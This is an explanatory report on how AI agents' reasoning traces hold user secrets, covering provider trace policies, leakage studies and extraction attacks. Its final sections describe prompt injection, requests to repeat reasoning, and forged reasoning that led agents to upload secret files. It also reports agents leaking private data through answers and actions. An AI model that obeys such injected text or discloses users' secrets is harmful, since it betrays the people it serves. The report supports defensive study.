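# Extracting user secrets from the reasoning of AI agents: attacks, defences and the cost to transparency

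## How an agent's reasoning comes to hold user secrets, and who can read it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The full text of those steps is the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought. The message or action the model produces afterwards is the final answer. Most of the strongest AI models are now reasoning models, and companies use them to run personal agents, which are AI systems that act for one person and have access to that person's data and accounts.

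An agent working on a task often copies personal data into its reasoning trace, including data that it rightly leaves out of its answer. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, found this in many models, and they argue that developers are too optimistic when they treat the trace as internal and therefore safe. The risk depends on where the trace goes, which varies by provider and has changed a good deal since 2024.

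### What the model writes before it answers

A trace is text that the model produces in the same way as its answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, so researchers can run it and read its whole trace. GPT-OSS writes a marker that opens an analysis channel, then its trace, then a marker that opens the final channel, then the answer. A small program detects the markers and sends the trace to a separate stream. The separation between trace and answer therefore depends on a convention that the model learned in training, and models sometimes fail to follow it correctly.

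According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, the models use their reasoning to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what fails. Restating matters for privacy because it can copy secrets from the question into the reasoning. OpenAI says its models' reasoning runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for a lot of detail. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to run a search or submit a form, for example, and it can reason about each result before making the next call.

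All of this draws on the model's context: the instructions, user data, tool results and retained reasoning that it can read at a given moment. A personal agent needs private data in its context to do its job, such as a card number to make a payment. Developers cannot easily predict which details a request will require, so a simple design is to supply the user's whole profile and let the model choose. Green and colleagues used this design in one of their two tests. Each prompt contains an invented person's profile with 26 fields, from name and age to health conditions, and the model has to judge whether a particular field belongs in a particular task.

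### A restaurant booking

Suppose an agent holds its user's age (41), a diagnosis of epilepsy and a payment card number, and the user asks it to book a table for dinner. The restaurant takes a deposit, so the agent gives it the card number. The booking form also has a box for age. The agent writes in its trace that the user is 41, that a dinner reservation does not require an age, and that it should leave the box empty. It may reason the same way about the diagnosis when it reaches the box for special requests. The restaurant receives only the name, time and card number it needs, but the age and diagnosis are now in the trace. This is a trace-only leak, in which protected data appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

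Green and colleagues report a similar real case. They told DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to use a placeholder for any personal data in its reasoning, then asked it for a user's age during a restaurant booking. The model used the placeholder, concluded that the restaurant did not need the age, closed its reasoning and refused. It then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41. The researchers attribute most such repetition of text from the model's context or reasoning trace to simple recollection. A model that has to decide whether to disclose a user's age tends to write the age down while deciding.

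Whether any of this counts as a leak depends on who receives the data. Researchers apply the standard of contextual privacy, under which information should flow only to recipients for whom it is appropriate in the situation. The standard comes from Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the proper flow of information within a social context. The restaurant may receive the card but not the diagnosis, while a neurologist may receive the diagnosis but doesn't need the card until billing. "User secret" therefore has to be defined relative to a recipient, as data in the agent's context that the user would not want that recipient to have, rather than by a fixed list of sensitive fields.

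An agent that never disclosed anything would also fail the standard, because it could not do tasks such as booking a table. Green and colleagues therefore give each model two scores, one for utility (in the profile test, how many of the appropriate fields it shares) and one for privacy (how often it shares no inappropriate ones).

This standard is hard to apply to a reasoning trace because the trace has no settled recipient. The user knows that the restaurant will read the booking form, but who will read the reasoning depends on the model's provider, the developer that built the agent, and what their software does with the text.

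### The forms in which reasoning leaves the model

Reasoning can leave the model as a full trace, a summary, an encrypted block or an entry in a stored log. The usual form has changed in a short time.

OpenAI set the precedent for hiding reasoning when it released o1 in September 2024, showing users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages. By contrast, in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Its paid service returned the whole trace, which DeepSeek invited customers to "view, display, and distill" (to distil is to train another model on the output).

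Other companies first showed their models' full reasoning and later withheld it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Google removed raw thoughts from its developer interface for the Gemini models, and later from AI Studio, its site for trying them out. Developers objected in a forum thread, *Massive Regression*. Google replied there that it would work on better summaries and that developers whose agents call tools could now pass the reasoning along in encrypted form.

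At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally return reasoning as summaries and encrypted blocks. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows that its V4 models still return the full trace as readable text. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and its newer models provide one only if the customer asks. Google and OpenAI also provide summaries only on request, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic has recently added progress updates, short notes that some Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching the agent. A customer can display these and keep the rest of the reasoning hidden.

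Providers send the encrypted block to the customer because they do not always store conversations on their own servers, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). When they don't, the customer's software has to send the history back with each request, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Encryption lets the provider hand over that reasoning in a form the customer can neither read nor alter, then decrypt it when it returns. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that encryption also stops competitors from harvesting the reasoning to train their own models.

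In the diner example, a sentence about epilepsy may be stored, encrypted, on computers that the provider does not control. This matters because researchers showed in 2026 that the encryption did not fully protect the text. Anthropic and OpenAI now tie the encrypted blocks from several newer models to the conversation and the account that produced them.

Agent software commonly keeps a log of each session, which can include whatever the provider returned, along with the tool results and the user's messages. DeepSeek returns a readable reasoning trace, while the other three providers return a summary, an encrypted block or both. Panfilov and colleagues observe that developers frequently publish their logs, unaware of what the encrypted blocks contain. The provider may also hold a copy, because OpenAI and Google each offer a mode that keeps the conversation and its reasoning on their own servers.

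### How long the reasoning stays in context

An attacker can get a model to repeat its earlier reasoning only if that reasoning is still in the model's context. Providers' rules for keeping reasoning there are based on turns. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the model has completed its response, however many tool calls it makes. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning usually stays in the context between tool calls, so that the model can continue it when a result arrives, and is removed when the turn ends.

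This is fairly protective for a chatbot but much less so for an agent. An agent can search for a restaurant, read its website and fill in the form within a single turn. The line giving the user's age stays in the context throughout, while text written by strangers is added to the same context.

The usual arrangement is also going out of date. Claude models now keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, starting with Opus 4.5 in the larger Opus series and Sonnet 4.6 in the mid-sized Sonnet series. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6. DeepSeek's service ignores old reasoning if the model called no tool, but if it did call one, the customer must send that reasoning back in every later turn. Agents call tools all the time, so their reasoning is usually kept. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can exclude older reasoning, but both companies recommend keeping it for continuity on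 long tasks.

The four providers' documentation currently gives these defaults:

| Provider | What the customer can read | Encrypted copy | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary; off by default on newer models | In every thinking block | Newer models keep it, older ones drop it |
| OpenAI | Summary, on request | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | GPT-5.6 models use it, earlier ones do not |
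| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | Summary, on request | In every thought step | Google's server manages it, or the customer resends it all |
| DeepSeek (V4) | Full trace | None | Kept if the model called a tool |

### Prompt injection and the three attackers

A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into a conversation with the model. In an indirect injection, the model reads the text in a document, web page or tool result while doing a task, so the attacker doesn't need to talk to the model.

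Much of the research on extracting reasoning has little to do with personal data. Qu and colleagues tried to recover whole traces on mathematics, coding and science questions to obtain the provider's proprietary reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe a "first-party attacker" with the same aim, a paying customer who sends the model questions and tries to decode the hidden reasoning that comes back. A user's own data is a different target, as are the records of third parties that an agent guards, such as the other guests' bookings held by the restaurant's own AI system. The same trick may work against all of these targets, but a success rate measured on algebra problems is weak evidence of how well it would extract medical details. A model may handle those details with more care, or an attacker may find them easier to get because a single number is enough.

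The booking agent's user faces three kinds of attacker, who differ in what they control and what they can read.

One possible attacker is someone who writes content that the agent reads, such as a review of the restaurant with hidden instructions to AI agents. This attacker cannot see the trace and may not see the answer, so the attack also has to make the agent put the secret somewhere the attacker can look, such as a form field or a message. A malicious tool can both deliver the instructions and collect the secret. In Qu and colleagues' set-up, the attacker's tool returned instructions to the model and recorded whatever the model wrote in its next call. Their attacker also asked the original question, which a stranger attacking somebody else's agent could not count on doing.

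Another is the party that the agent talks to, here the restaurant or its booking system. It controls its own messages and reads the agent's replies, so it can try direct injection and see at once whether it worked. It does not normally see the trace, but if the agent's developer displays the reasoning in the same window, it needs no attack. In that case, DeepSeek-R1 would have revealed the user's age when it resumed reasoning after its refusal.

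The last is someone who obtains the agent's logs, either by stealing them or because a developer posted them online. This person has no control over the agent while it runs, so cannot steer it towards a particular secret, but may be able to search thousands of finished sessions. Panfilov and colleagues' "third-party attacker" is of this kind when collecting encrypted blocks from published logs. The attacker can read a full trace directly, but if the log holds only encrypted blocks, they must first find a way to turn them back into text.

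## Controlled tests of how much private data appears in reasoning

How much these attackers can gain depends on how often reasoning traces contain secrets. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this by giving models invented personal data and searching the text the models wrote before answering. A secret in a trace does harm only if someone reads it, and these tests don't measure how likely that is. The reported rates range from 3% of replies to nearly all of them, mostly because the researchers gave the models different tasks and defined leaks differently.

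### The Leaky Thoughts tests

In June 2025 Green and colleagues compared 13 open-weight models as personal agents, ranging in size from 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They left out commercial models, many of which hide the raw reasoning trace. The researchers ran five ordinary language models with and without an instruction to think step by step. The other eight were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and several smaller models that had learned to reason from stronger models' output.

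Their profile test covers 20 invented people and eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. For each person and scenario, there is a separate prompt for each of the 26 fields, making 4,160 prompts. The researchers took the scenarios and the labels for what is appropriate to share from AirGapAgent, a 2024 benchmark whose data its developers had not released. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the profiles. It also picked out any personal data in the models' traces and answers, which the researchers matched against the profile.

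The instructions in this test forbid the model from revealing unnecessary data in its trace or its answer, and allow it to replace a value with a placeholder, such as a tag that stands for the age. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. All eight wrote down real profile data much more often, in 19% of traces for s1-32B, 78% for s1.1-32B and between 49% and 55% for the other six.

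Low placeholder use doesn't necessarily mean that a model disobeyed the prompt. Placeholders were optional, and a model could also comply by writing "the user's age" without giving the number. s1-32B used placeholders in fewer than 1% of its traces, yet four-fifths of those traces contained no profile data. The share of traces with real data is a better measure of disobedience, though it may be somewhat too high because it counts a trace with any value from the profile, perhaps including values the task required. Still, a rate of about half in six models of very different sizes is too high for the counting method to explain. The lowest and highest rates, 19% for s1 and 78% for s1.1, come from models that share a base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, so the difference is probably due to their later training.

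A more serious weakness of the profile test is that every prompt names the field being tested, which draws the model's attention to it. An agent filling in a form does get requests like this, but much of the time an agent will have a profile in its context while doing something unrelated to most of the fields. The test does not measure how often the agent would restate those fields during such tasks.

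Green and colleagues also used AgentDAM, a more realistic benchmark in which an agent works on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites. The agent reads each page as text, has private material such as a chat or an email to draw on, and can take up to ten actions. Reasoning models wrote up to six times as much before acting as ordinary models told to think step by step, and the longer traces tended to contain more private data. Running one part of the benchmark took up to 18 hours on two high-end processors, so the researchers did most of their analysis on the less realistic profile test. The percentages that other researchers usually cite therefore come from the profile test.

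### Longer reasoning, safer answers and leakier traces

Green and colleagues also varied how long the models reasoned, using three reasoning models and three of the profiles. Unrestricted traces averaged 350 tokens, and they made each model reason for half, one, two and three times that length. If a model began to end its reasoning early, the software replaced the closing marker with a phrase such as "Wait" to make it continue. At the limit, the software closed the reasoning itself. In another condition, the software closed the reasoning before it started, but the models sometimes reasoned anyway.

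Increasing the reasoning from 175 tokens to 1,050 raised the privacy score for answers by 9.85 percentage points on average, and also raised the share of traces with at least one private field by 12.35 points. Utility fell by 7.8 points for R1-Qwen-14B and 3.5 points for R1-Llama-70B, and barely changed for QwQ-32B. But switching reasoning off altogether lowered the three models' utility by 10.75 points on average.

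The researchers think each "Wait" leads the model to reconsider its latest decision by going back over the data. It then tends to share less, whether or not sharing was appropriate. Under these conditions, an agent booking a table would be less likely to tell the restaurant about its user's epilepsy, but more likely to mention it in its trace, where anyone who obtained the log could read it.

It is less clear that models that reason at length on their own would behave the same way. A phrase that software inserts after a model has reached a decision may make it more cautious in a way that ordinary long reasoning does not. The trace measure also tends to rise with length, because it records only whether at least one private field appears, and adding text cannot remove a field. Some of the 12.35-point increase would probably have occurred even if the models had copied data at a constant rate.

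### Asking a model to show its steps

The budget experiment mostly compares long traces with short ones, while *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compares visible reasoning with none. The researchers tested two commercial models, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, and four open-weight ones: Llama 3.3, Mixtral, Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In each trial, they gave the model one piece of invented personal data in a prompt and then asked for it back, either directly or with an instruction to set out its steps before giving a final answer. They ran 100 trials for each of 11 types of data and counted a leak whenever the data reappeared in the steps or in the answer.

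Leakage averaged 52.3% with the plain request and 86.3% with the request for steps. It rose in all six models, from 17% to 64% in o3, from 56% to 99% in Llama 3.3, and from 92% to 99% in Mixtral, where it was already high. With steps, the models repeated names, job titles and similar details in 98% of trials, but the more sensitive card and social security numbers in only 55%. Asking for steps could remove this protection. Llama 3.3 revealed social security numbers in 4% of trials when asked plainly and in all of them when asked for steps.

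These rates are much higher than those in the profile test, but they measure something different. The researchers asked for the secret outright, in a conversation where the user had supplied it, so repeating it would normally be helpful. Repetition counts as a leak only because Ahrend and colleagues assume the assistant has a policy against restating personal data. The prompts also described the scenario as fictional, which may have made the models more likely to repeat the secret.

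The researchers switched off the models' native thinking where they could and prompted them to show steps, so the steps were text written for the user to read rather than a reasoning trace in the usual sense. In 35% of cases o3 replied that it could not share its internal reasoning, and gave no steps. The request for steps was also more insistent than a plain question, since it included an instruction to recall the earlier conversation and a slot for the answer. Some of the 34-point difference may come from that wording. The result is most relevant to developers who ask an ordinary model to explain its working to the user, and it is weaker evidence about what a reasoning model writes in private.

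Ahrend and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning, with limits of up to 1,035 tokens, but their results differed from those of the earlier budget experiment. In most models, leakage jumped as soon as any reasoning was possible and then stayed level. In o3 it climbed gradually from almost nothing to 53%, but the shorter limits often cut o3 off before it had finished. The most likely reason for the different results is the amount of data available. Ahrend and colleagues gave the model one secret and asked for it, so a model that was going to write it down could do so at once. With a 26-field profile, a model can reveal more fields as its reasoning gets longer.

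### Secrets that appear only in the trace

Secrets that appear only in an agent's reasoning trace matter more than those that also appear in its answer, because anyone who checks only the answer will conclude that the agent behaved well. If the answer already contains the secret, the trace gives an attacker little new information. Two studies have counted trace-only leaks directly, one using conclusions about the user and the other using records about third parties.

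*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that use several tools. In one example, an agent prepares an expense report from its user's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. No single source reveals that the user is looking for a new job, but the agent infers it from a lunch on the statement, a contact entry that identifies the other diner as a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. It then includes this conclusion in a report to the user's manager. The researchers created 1,000 fictional tasks of this type, each of which the agent could complete without mentioning the sensitive conclusion. They gave the models stored tool results instead of access to live services.

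The test used four models with reasoning switched on: Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 4,000 outputs, 2,855 contained the sensitive conclusion in both the trace and the answer, 402 only in the answer, 440 only in the trace and 303 in neither. The trace-only rate of 11.0% is low mainly because the models disclosed the conclusion so often in their answers. Among the 743 outputs whose answers omitted the conclusion, 59% had it in the trace.

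These leaks reveal something the model worked out, so they are harder to recognise than a copied card number. Language models judged whether each text stated or clearly implied the conclusion, and people who checked a sample agreed with their judgements of answers in about 90% of cases. Trace leakage was 68% for Gemini and between 82% and 90% for the other three models, but these rates are not directly comparable because the researchers could only examine the reasoning that each provider exposed. Google exposes a summary, so Gemini's full reasoning may have contained more leaks.

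The second study deals with records that an agent guards for an organisation. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), Otroshi Shahreza set up models as assistants for a hospital, an employer, a tax office, a health insurer and a social service. Each assistant's instructions contained three invented records, including a diagnosis and a social security number, and a rule that it could give personal data only to the person concerned. The logged-in user tried to obtain somebody else's record, using 630 requests in six languages. Some requests were direct, some offered a false value for the model to correct, and others asked for a translation, summary or export.

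With thinking switched on, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained a protected record in the trace but not in the answer. Otroshi Shahreza also asked most of the models 270 yes-or-no questions about another person's record. A one-word answer cannot contain an identifier, so for these questions this percentage is the share of traces that restated the record.

| Model | Record in the answer | Record only in the trace | Record in the trace, yes-or-no questions |
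|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 73% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 36% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 62% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 78% |

A low trace-only rate can be a good or bad sign. Apertus 8B, the smaller version of an open Swiss model, had a rate of 7% because it usually revealed the record in its answer. Gemma 4 31B had a rate of 3% because it rarely wrote the record anywhere. Answers alone were most misleading for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which almost never leaked a protected record in its answers but included one in its reasoning in half of its replies.

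Otroshi Shahreza also asked the assistants questions unrelated to anyone's data, a check that the profile test lacks. When the user asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think restated other people's records in 32% of replies. The other six models did so in 7% or fewer, and questions about opening hours produced even lower rates. So the high rates in these studies depend heavily on asking a question that points to the secret. For most models, having personal data in the context is not enough to bring it into the trace, but one of the seven was an exception, so it is unsafe to assume this of an untested model.

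Detecting leaks in a trace is harder than detecting them in an answer. Two language models checked samples of Otroshi Shahreza's automatic results and agreed with them on about 95% of answers, but on only 74% and 85% of traces. They disagreed partly because a trace often repeats a diagnosis that the user mentioned in the question, which the models counted as a leak and the automatic check deliberately ignored. The other studies could also have missed leaks. Ahrend and colleagues searched for the original wording, so they would have missed paraphrases, and Green and colleagues relied on a small model to find the data before matching it.

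The people in these tests are also all invented. Real records are longer and messier than the test profiles, and a model may handle a real patient's file more carefully than an obviously invented one, or less carefully if the sensitive part is buried in an email. The tests are good for comparing models and conditions, but they don't estimate how many of a deployed agent's traces contain secrets.

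### Whether reasoning makes the answer leak more

Secrets can appear in a reasoning model's trace as well as in its answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models are more likely than other models to disclose them in the answer.

The effect of reasoning on privacy differs between the two settings, even within one paper. In the profile test of Green and colleagues, six of the eight reasoning models gave less private answers than the ordinary model from the same family. The worst was s1.1-32B, whose privacy score was 27 points lower. On the simulated websites, seven of the eight were more private than their ordinary counterparts, some by only one point and others by 11. Qiao and colleagues also found that reasoning improved privacy in tool use. Turning it on in the same four models reduced leakage in the answers from 89.4% to a still high 81.4%, with almost no change in how often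 they completed the task.

Conversations between two agents gave a different result. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the memories of an invented person and had the two talk for six turns, for instance as a tenant and a landlord. They counted inappropriate details in the messages but did not examine the reasoning traces. The thinking version of Qwen3-8B leaked 2.2% of the details it should have withheld, compared with 1.8% for the non-thinking version. The thinking and non-thinking 4-billion-parameter models leaked 4.0% and 3.6%, respectively.

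Sharma and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently leak more, but two differences of 0.4 points are weak evidence for that. The larger thinking model also shared more information in general. Its leaks and the share of necessary details it passed on both rose by about a fifth. A general increase in sharing is a less likely explanation for the smaller pair, because the thinking version passed on hardly any more of the necessary details.

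In other comparisons, the effect of reasoning reverses when the instructions change. Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, turned thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B. With no protection, thinking raised the rate of sensitive content in answers from 74% to 84%. When the model's drafts went through repeated rounds of criticism and rewriting, thinking lowered the rate from 47% to 42%. They suggest that reasoning amplifies whatever aim the model has, helping it draw sensitive inferences when it aims to be helpful and remove them when it aims to be safe. However, they tested only one small model, and the questions were mostly about public claims. They also counted damaging and false statements as leaks alongside personal attributes, so the results are weak evidence about leaks of a user's own data.

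A third comparison does not fit very well with the idea that reasoning amplifies the aim in the prompt. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with reasoning models that developers had made from them, and scored only the final answers. The prompts contained the personal details of five people. When the prompt included three examples of a model refusing to disclose such details, the ordinary models leaked in 22% of cases and the versions fine-tuned on reasoning examples leaked in 83%, although amplification should have made the fine-tuned versions leak less. When the three examples encouraged disclosure, the fine-tuned models leaked slightly less than the ordinary ones, 88% against 97%. The simplest explanation is that this training made the models less responsive to examples of either kind. The difference would then be a side effect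 of how developers produce reasoning models, not necessarily of reasoning before a particular answer.

Otroshi Shahreza avoided that problem by testing the same models with and without thinking, using third-party records. Thinking reduced answer leaks from 55% to 42% in Qwen3 8B but increased them from 69% to 79% in Apertus 8B. The difference seems to come from how the models use their reasoning. In one test, users claimed to be another person's authorised representative while logged in under somebody else's name. Gemma 4 12B used its reasoning to compare the two names, and its disclosures fell from 84% to 3%. Apertus 8B was fooled more often, and its disclosures rose from 31% to 57%.

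Reasoning can also cause an apparently safe answer to reveal private information. When asked whether somebody had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B looked up the diagnosis in its trace before deciding whether to respond. It refused for 75% of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not, and it answered with a plain "no" for most people without one. A user who knew this pattern could treat a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis. Searching the answer for names or numbers would not detect this leak.

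On balance, whether reasoning makes answers leak more or less private data depends on the model, its training and the task, so a developer has to test the particular combination. There is much more consistent evidence that reasoning creates additional text that contains secrets.

### Why models write the secrets down

To find out how the data gets into the text, Green and colleagues labelled 200 leaks by hand, half from traces and half from answers. In 74.8% of the trace leaks, the model recalled a single field. In another 16.5% it recalled several fields, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name.

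Leaks in answers had more varied causes. The most common, at 39.8%, was a misjudgement of the situation, such as deciding that a job interviewer might need to know how many hours a week the user exercises. In 15.6% the model treated the field as less sensitive than another, and in 10.9% it assumed that the requester had a good reason for asking. Only 9.4% involved reasoning that spilled over into the answer, as in DeepSeek-R1's restaurant booking. In a separate count across all the prompts, the researchers found such spillover in 5.55% of answers on average and in 26.4% for s1. The sample of labelled leaks is small and the paper's own authors labelled them, so the figures for the minor categories are rough, but the contrast with leaks in the reasoning is large enough to matter in practice. Teaching a model better judgement about what to disclose would address most of the answer leaks, but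 might not reduce the amount of private data in the trace.

One possible explanation for "recollection" is that writing a value down helps the model to think, much as it helps a person doing a sum. The best support comes from questions that require a calculation. Otroshi Shahreza asked models for facts the user had no right to know, such as the age difference between the user and somebody else, then asked again with an altered record that changed the correct answer. With thinking off, the models got both versions right in 2% to 26% of pairs. With thinking on, Apertus 8B managed 91% and Qwen3 8B managed 75%, and their traces show them retrieving the birth dates and working from them.

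The two Gemma 4 models restated few records in their reasoning traces when a user simply tried to obtain one, presumably because they could refuse by applying the rule. When the question called for a calculation, they restated the record in more than 60% of cases, even though they then almost always declined to answer. They seem to consult the data only when they need it to understand what the question involves.

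Other results suggest that many restatements are unnecessary. Green and colleagues let models finish reasoning about a user's gender or phone number, changed the form of the value in the trace (from "Female" to "Woman", for example), and checked which form appeared in the answer. Most models tended to use the form in the original profile. A model that takes the value from the profile has little need for the copy in its trace. However, the test only covers how models reproduce a value, and the copy might still help determine whether the model should share it. Most models became less useful when the researchers replaced the values in finished traces with placeholders. Such uses can't explain why Olmo 3 7B Think recited patients' and taxpayers' records when asked about a form deadline.

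The rival explanation is that models are poor at following instructions while they reason. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for four Qwen3 models on a standard test with instructions that a program can check. The models followed between 70% and 90% of the instructions when writing their answers, but between 34% and 39% in their traces. One would expect this gap if developers train models to follow instructions in the answer and pay little attention to whether they do so in the trace.

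Puerto and colleagues then tried to improve how well models follow instructions in the trace. They took solutions to school mathematics problems and rewrote the reasoning to follow instructions about format, style or method, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. They trained six models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters on these examples, with separate adjustments for the trace and the answer. Scores on two privacy tests rose by about 22 percentage points on average, and by 52 in the best case. The trace training contained nothing about personal data, so the gain is good evidence that part of the problem is a general failure to follow instructions.

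This evidence is not conclusive. The training may have changed the length or content of the traces in ways that left less room for copying. The researchers also looked for exact matches with the secrets, so a reworded secret would have counted as an improvement. The gains sometimes came with a loss of utility. A model should be able to stop restating data without losing utility if restating it were wholly pointless, so the loss might mean that it helps the model think. The loss could equally be damage from narrow training on small models.

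Both explanations are probably right. A model writes a value down because that is sometimes useful and because its training gave it little reason not to. An instruction not to do this would then have less effect in the trace than in the answer. Otroshi Shahreza tested such an instruction by adding a sentence to the confidentiality rule that told the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning. The addition did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any of the seven models with results, and in Olmo 3 7B Think the rate rose from 13% to 17%.

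## Experiments that make an agent repeat its reasoning to an attacker

An attacker who cannot see an agent's reasoning trace can try to make the agent copy it somewhere the attacker can see it. Researchers have tried this with plain requests, forged reasoning, worked examples and malicious tools. Most of them were trying to extract something other than a user's own data.

### Four conditions for a leak

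When the agent books a table for a 41-year-old user with epilepsy, the restaurant can learn the diagnosis from the agent's reasoning only if the agent writes it in the trace, perhaps while considering the box for special requests. The trace must also be in the model's context when the restaurant asks the agent to repeat it. The model must then restate the diagnosis where the restaurant can read it, such as in a message or a form field.

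The chance of a leak is the product of four probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. Nobody has measured all four for one agent, so these numbers are invented: a 50% chance that the diagnosis enters the trace, a 90% chance that the trace is still in context, a 25% chance that the model restates the diagnosis when asked, and an 80% chance that the restaurant can read the result. The risk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 9%. Halving any one of the probabilities halves the risk, and reducing any one to zero removes it.

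That is the risk from a single request, but the restaurant can ask again. Repeating the request helps only if the diagnosis entered the trace. If it did, and each request independently has a 25% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Ten requests therefore raise the overall risk to 34%.

| Change to the example (invented figures) | Risk from one request | Risk from ten requests |
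|---|---|---|
| No change | 9% | 34% |
| Halve the chance that the secret enters the trace | 4.5% | 17% |
| Halve the chance that the model restates it | 4.5% | 27% |
| Halve the chance that the attacker can read the result | 4.5% | 17% |
| Remove the trace from the context | 0% | 0% |

So a defence that makes the model refuse more often protects less against a persistent attacker than one that keeps the secret out of the trace. Real requests are not independent, though, because a model that has refused once may keep refusing, or the attacker may improve after each failure.

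The calculation also leaves out some of the ways an attacker could get the diagnosis. It is in the user's profile as well as in the trace, so an attacker can ask for the profile instead. The trace adds to the risk when the agent guards the profile more closely than its reasoning, or when the secret is something the agent inferred that appears only in the trace.

An agent can also reveal a secret without restating it. *AgentTell* (2026) describes 7,630 sessions in which a browser agent had learned a private fact before reaching a choice on a website. In 1,383 sessions the agent had noted beforehand that it would not share the fact, but in 57% of those its choice revealed the fact anyway. In one case Claude noted that it would not tell a new site about the user's subscription, then opened that site's guide for subscribers to the Plus plan. The booking agent could similarly reveal the diagnosis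 by opening a restaurant's page for guests with epilepsy, and a filter that searches outgoing text for the diagnosis would not catch it.

### Asking for the reasoning

The simplest attack is to ask the model to repeat its reasoning. Green and colleagues added this instruction to the end of the prompts in their profile test. For comparison, they ran another attack that told the model to repeat its original instructions. The reasoning contained at least one private field that was missing from the repeated instructions in 24.7% of cases on average, and in 49.5% for s1.1-32B, the model whose traces most often contained profile data.

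These figures measure what the reasoning adds, not the success rate of either attack. The prompt contains the whole profile, so a model that recited it in full would reveal all 26 fields, leaving nothing for the reasoning to add. In about a quarter of cases, then, the recital was incomplete or missing, and the reasoning revealed some of the missing fields. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning is worth attacking even when the same data is elsewhere in the context.

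The set-up helped the attacker by putting the attack text in the same prompt as the profile, with nothing to mark it as an outsider's. A restaurant's request would normally reach the agent as a tool result or a message from somebody else, and developers train models to treat such text as information, not as commands. On the other hand, the attack was simple, and the researchers had not tuned it to any model. Models released since mid-2025 may respond differently.

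An agent can also reveal its reasoning without being asked. Green and colleagues found that reasoning accidentally spilled into 5.55% of answers on average, and into 6.0% of DeepSeek-R1's, so the problem is not confined to small models. If every reply independently carried the average risk, an agent that sent ten messages to a restaurant would reveal some of its reasoning in more than 40% of conversations. Many of those spills would be harmless. The researchers detected spills by searching answers for phrases that typically open a reasoning trace, such as "Okay,", so they also counted reasoning that contained no private data.

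### Text that imitates the model's own reasoning

Because many models now ignore blunt commands hidden in web pages, some attackers write text that the model treats as its own reasoning. They want data that the model is meant to protect, and usually have no interest in the reasoning trace itself.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested OpenAI models as agents with access to a computer that held a file of secrets. Each agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. Most of the models obeyed in 0% to 2% of attempts, but the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of the upload, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

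The quality of the forged argument made little difference. In a related test with harmful questions, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%. Imitating the target's style of reasoning mattered much more. When another model rephrased the forgeries to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

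Ye and colleagues attribute this to how models recognise who is speaking. Software tags each part of the context as user text, a tool result, the model's reasoning and so on. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity which tag a passage was in. They used identical passages in different tags, so the probes could not use style to tell the tags apart. They then put a whole conversation about gardening, including the model's reasoning, inside tags for user text. The probe for gpt-oss-20b still rated the reasoning as 85% likely to be the model's own, the same as with the correct tags.

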